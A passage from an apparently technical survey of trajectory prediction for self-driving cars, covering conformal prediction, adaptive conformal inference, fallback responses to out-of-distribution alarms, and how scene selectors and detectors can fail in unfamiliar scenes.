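The unfamiliar cases in this test were also artificial. Guo and Su shifted recorded positions by up to 1 metre, which raised the average ADE from 1.17 to 2.89 metres. They did not move a predictor to a new city or from a highway to a roundabout, so the false-alarm rates for those changes could be quite different.

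### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction surrounds a forecast with a region that should contain the true position a chosen share of the time. Suppose a developer has 1,000 forecast errors from highway driving that wasn't used in training. To get a 90% region, the developer takes the 901st smallest error, say 3 metres, and draws a circle of that radius around each new forecast.

The method works because a new highway error is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking when it joins the other 1,000. The chance that it ranks among the lowest 901 is 901/1,001, or just over 90%. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve, and the predictor doesn't have to be accurate, although the circle is larger for a poor one.

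The guarantee holds only if the new case resembles the old ones. At an intersection, 35% of the errors might exceed 3 metres, so the circle would contain the true position only 65% of the time. Collecting a separate set of errors for each scene type would help if the car can identify the scene type and the developer has data for it.

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, is meant to handle such shifts. Tong and colleagues mention adaptive conformal prediction as another use of the theory behind their changing weights. The method adjusts the target miss rate α after each result:

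new α = old α + γ (0.1 − m)

Here m is 1 if the true position fell outside the region and 0 if it fell inside, and γ sets how fast α adjusts. With γ = 0.01, each miss lowers α by 0.009 and each hit raises it by 0.001. After five misses in a row, α falls from 0.10 to 0.055, and the radius becomes the 946th smallest error instead of the 901st.

Over a long drive, this brings the overall miss rate close to 10% even if the traffic changes, but it doesn't guarantee 90% coverage in each scene. A car's forecasts could miss 7% of the time on highways and 37% at intersections, and still average 10% if nine tenths of them were made on highways. If errors at the intersection are larger than all 1,000 stored from the highway, the method can restore coverage only by using a region of unlimited size, which leaves the planner no safe path.

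### What to do after an alarm

A detector improves safety only if the car has a safer way to drive when the detector flags a scene. Guo and Su intend their monitor to trigger a fallback, but they leave connecting it to a planner for future work.

Slowing down is the simplest fallback. It shortens the stopping distance and gives the predictor more time to correct its forecast. If a false alarm makes the car drive 200 metres at 10 m/s instead of 15, it loses about 7 seconds. On a highway, sudden braking is more dangerous, because the driver behind may not expect it. The motorcycles that ran into the back of two Zoox cars show the danger of braking for a hazard that isn't there.

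Switching to a simple predictor causes less disruption but may not help. On Waymo, the constant-velocity baseline had a minFDE of 16.64 metres, while MTR, trained on a different dataset, had a minFDE of 9.79 metres. At a junction, a straight-line forecast will be wrong for every car that turns, so the fallback should depend on the scene.

Handing control to a person works only if someone is ready to take over. The operator in Tempe took the wheel too late, and a robotaxi may have no driver. Frequent false alarms would probably make people slower to respond to a real one.

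Whether a fallback is worthwhile depends on how often the alarms are correct. If one in 26 is correct, there are 25 false alarms for every real one, so the benefit of responding to a real alarm must be more than 25 times the harm of responding to a false one. Leaving a slightly larger gap may meet that condition, but stopping in a highway lane almost certainly won't. A car could therefore respond mildly to a weak alarm and take stronger measures only when the evidence builds up.

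### When the selector or detector fails

Selectors and detectors are usually fitted to data, as predictors are, so they can fail in new scenes for the same reasons. This problem affects both the critical-scene classifier of Da and colleagues and a router trained in one city to predict when a network's forecasts are reliable. Lu warns that a selector could reject a cautious predictor when the car most needs it.

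A developer could test for this by holding back a whole scene type, such as roundabouts, when training the predictors and the selector, then counting how often the selector picks the worse forecast at roundabouts and how often the detector raises an alarm. Lu tested the selector only on nuPlan-mini. Li and colleagues tested their router on a new dataset, but both datasets consist of vehicles in city traffic, so the result is little evidence of how the router would perform on highways, at roundabouts or in crowds.
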